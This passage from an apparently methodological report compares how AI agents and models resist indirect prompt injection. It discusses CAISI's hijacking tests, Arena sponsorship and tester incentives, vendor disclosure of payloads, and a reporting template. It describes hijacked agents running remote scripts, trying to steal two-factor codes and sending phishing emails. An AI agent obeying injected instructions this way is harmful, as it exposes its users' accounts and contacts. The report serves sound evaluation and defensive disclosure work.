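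Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Continue make a cleaner comparison because all three ran Sonnet 4.5. They had one partial result each, in three different tests. Some differences in the results have little to do with resisting injections. Claude Code was "safe" from the deceptive link because a terminal couldn't display one. Cursor and Cline ran the remote script "when explicitly instructed", which suggests that the tester's request contributed to the attack's success.

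The study records version numbers, and the researchers published logs and screenshots, so others can check the labels. One successful attack is enough to show a weakness, and several succeeded against Cursor 1.6.45. But four attacks are too few to estimate how often it would fail, and readers can infer little from the results about the versions on sale a year later.

### CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and US models

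CAISI has compared Chinese and US models on agent hijacking, its term for indirect prompt injection. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) covers three DeepSeek models and four US models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. In a simulated environment, agents running R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running the US frontier models.

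A ratio like this depends heavily on the smaller number. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that DeepSeek R1 tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for US models, a ratio of about nine. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, DeepSeek V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts and the leading US model in none, so there is no finite ratio. The pairs of rates are more informative than "12 times". News reports can also get the test conditions wrong. Ticong writes that CAISI ran all the models from local copies of their weights, which can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, because their makers never released the weights.

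The following summer, the gap looked different in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The assessment uses HijackEval, a private benchmark in which an agent works with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The benchmark covers four attacker goals and three attack surfaces. For each combination of model, goal and surface, CAISI used one set of scenarios to pick the strongest of 31 public attacks, then measured that attack's success rate on a separate set so that lucky successes wouldn't inflate it.

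None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated attacker to write new attacks for each model, with one goal on one surface and five independent runs. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models. CAISI calls it only "potentially" more robust than other Chinese open-weight models, which is appropriate because the test covered only one goal and one surface. CAISI shows the rates in charts but doesn't provide a table of counts, so readers can't easily recalculate them.

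In the hijacking tests, the US models ran with the safeguards that customers get, while the Chinese models ran on CAISI's own servers without added safeguards. This is a fair comparison for a company deciding whether to host GLM-5.2 itself or pay for a US service, but it doesn't show which country's models are more robust. CAISI also warns that results from the Chinese vendors' own services may differ.

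Comparisons between countries also depend on which models represent each country. In ClawSafety, attacks succeeded less often against Kimi K2.5 (60.8%) and DeepSeek V3 (67.5%) than against GPT-5.1 (75.0%). In LivePI, Kimi K2.5 had the second-best result, after Opus 4.6. For a company choosing a model, that model's own results are a better guide than its country of origin. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) doesn't update the hijacking comparison because it focuses on a different subject.

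### What each tester has to gain

A vendor's results are most believable when they go against its interests, as when Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than its predecessor. Using outside attackers and scenarios the vendor has never seen also makes results more believable, provided the outsiders can publish whatever they find.

Security firms that sell protection, such as PromptArmor, which publishes FrontierBreach, benefit if every model looks vulnerable. This incentive is more likely to inflate all the rates than to change the ranking, unless a ranked vendor is also a customer. Such firms should therefore disclose their customers. Gray Swan, which ran the Arena, describes even the best model's rate of 0.5% as "a persistent, exploitable attack surface". According to the research paper on the same competition, the rates should not be treated as measures of security in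 real use.

The UK AI Security Institute and several of the laboratories whose models were tested also sponsored the Arena, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the paper's authors. The results don't follow the sponsorship closely. Anthropic's models did best, and Google, which isn't a named partner, had the worst. But Amazon's Nova 1 Premier did badly although Amazon helped design the scenarios, and Grok 4 did well although its maker, xAI, isn't a named partner.

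The Arena anonymised model names, a sensible safeguard that limited bias among the attackers and also made the model selected by default effectively random. An experienced participant might still recognise a model from its writing. Anonymity also does not address bias in the organisers' own choices, such as the scenarios, the thinking settings and the concealment rule. Publishing those choices before the competition, and letting someone without a stake approve them, would deal with more of the problem.

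Government testers don't sell products, but they can have political goals. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models, and NIST published the DeepSeek results with a statement from the Commerce Secretary that "American AI dominates". CAISI is also the US government's main contact for the AI industry. CAISI says it helped analyze the Arena's data, so its results and the Arena's aren't fully independent. But CAISI also reported that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and that public attacks never hijacked it, and neither finding fit the Commerce Secretary's message. CAISI's comparisons would be easier to trust if it wrote down a fixed rule for choosing models before testing.

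### Notice to vendors and release of files

A comparison will usually uncover attacks that still work on products people are using. The tester should tell the affected vendors before publishing anything that would help an attacker. Other vendors may need to be told too, since attacks that beat a strong model often work on other models.

Huang and colleagues write that they disclosed their findings to affected vendors, but they give no dates and report no replies. They list disclosure to "additional vendors" as future work. Both of their papers print the payloads in full, so readers would want to know which vendors had time to respond.

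In ordinary software security, researchers often give vendors about 90 days to fix a flaw. Holding back a whole ranking for that long would make little sense, because a typical model is the newest for only about two months. The tester can publish the rates quickly, since they are of little use to an attacker, and hold back the payloads until the deadline. If the tester finds a serious flaw that the vendor can repair in days, such as OpenClaw's mislabelled group messages, they should report it to the vendor before the test ends.

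Every vendor should also have the same right of reply. Two weeks is probably enough to check a draft for factual errors, such as a wrong version, a misread setting or a broken scenario. The tester should correct real errors for all the products, list the changes made after vendors' comments, and publish or link to each reply. Vendors shouldn't be able to block publication or remove a result, and the tester should get this in writing before accepting money or special access. If a vendor has since fixed a weakness, the tester can add a dated retest next to the original result.

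| Material | Who should get it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rates, counts, versions and scoring rules | Everyone | Readers need them to check the ranking |
| The outcome of every attempt, without the payload text | Everyone | Others can redo the statistics |
| Successful payloads and full logs | The vendor whose product failed | The vendor needs them to reproduce the fault |
| Payloads that work on several products | All affected vendors and government security institutes | Publication could expose many users at once |
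| Payloads not yet used | Nobody outside the test | Later rounds depend on them |

The tester should retire any payloads it hands over. Wei and colleagues are cautious about release and say that any sharing of working payloads should support legitimate research while limiting misuse.

### A one-page reporting template

A report that fills in each row of the table below gives readers most of what they need to judge a comparison. The second and third columns apply the template to ClawSafety's main text. The paper's appendices add detail on the threat model and how the payloads were built.

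| What to report | ClawSafety | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The claim, and whether it concerns products, models or harnesses | Models differ in safety, and so do harnesses running the same model | Reported |
| Versions and settings | Names of five models and versions of three harnesses, but two different version numbers for OpenClaw and no thinking settings | Partly |
| Test dates and an expiry date | None | Missing |
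| What the attacker controls, knows and can spend | Control of one surface, with no limit on knowledge or effort | Partly |
| Scenarios and surfaces | 120 cases, with eight for each surface in each of five fields | Reported |
| Source of the payloads, and the models used to develop them | Refined by the researchers against unnamed models | Partly |
| Success rule, judge and the judge's error rates | The agent must complete the harmful action, but no judge or error rate | Partly |
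| Number of attempts and how they combine | Three runs per case, with the majority outcome counting | Reported |
| Counts that match the rates | Nanobot's 33.3% for web pages is impossible with 40 cases | Conflict |
| Utility with and without an attack | None | Missing |
| How often the agent read the payload | None | Missing |
| Confidence intervals and the unit of resampling | None | Missing |
| Results by surface, harm and scenario | Rates by surface, field and type of harm, but not for each case | Partly |
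| Funding and other interests | Authors' employers, but no funding statement | Partly |
| Notice to vendors and their replies | None | Missing |
| Which files are available, and to whom | A promise to release code and data | Partly |

Wei and colleagues recorded every tool call, so they probably wouldn't need new tests to supply the missing intervals, the results for each case and the share of runs that reached the payload. Only the clean runs would need more work.
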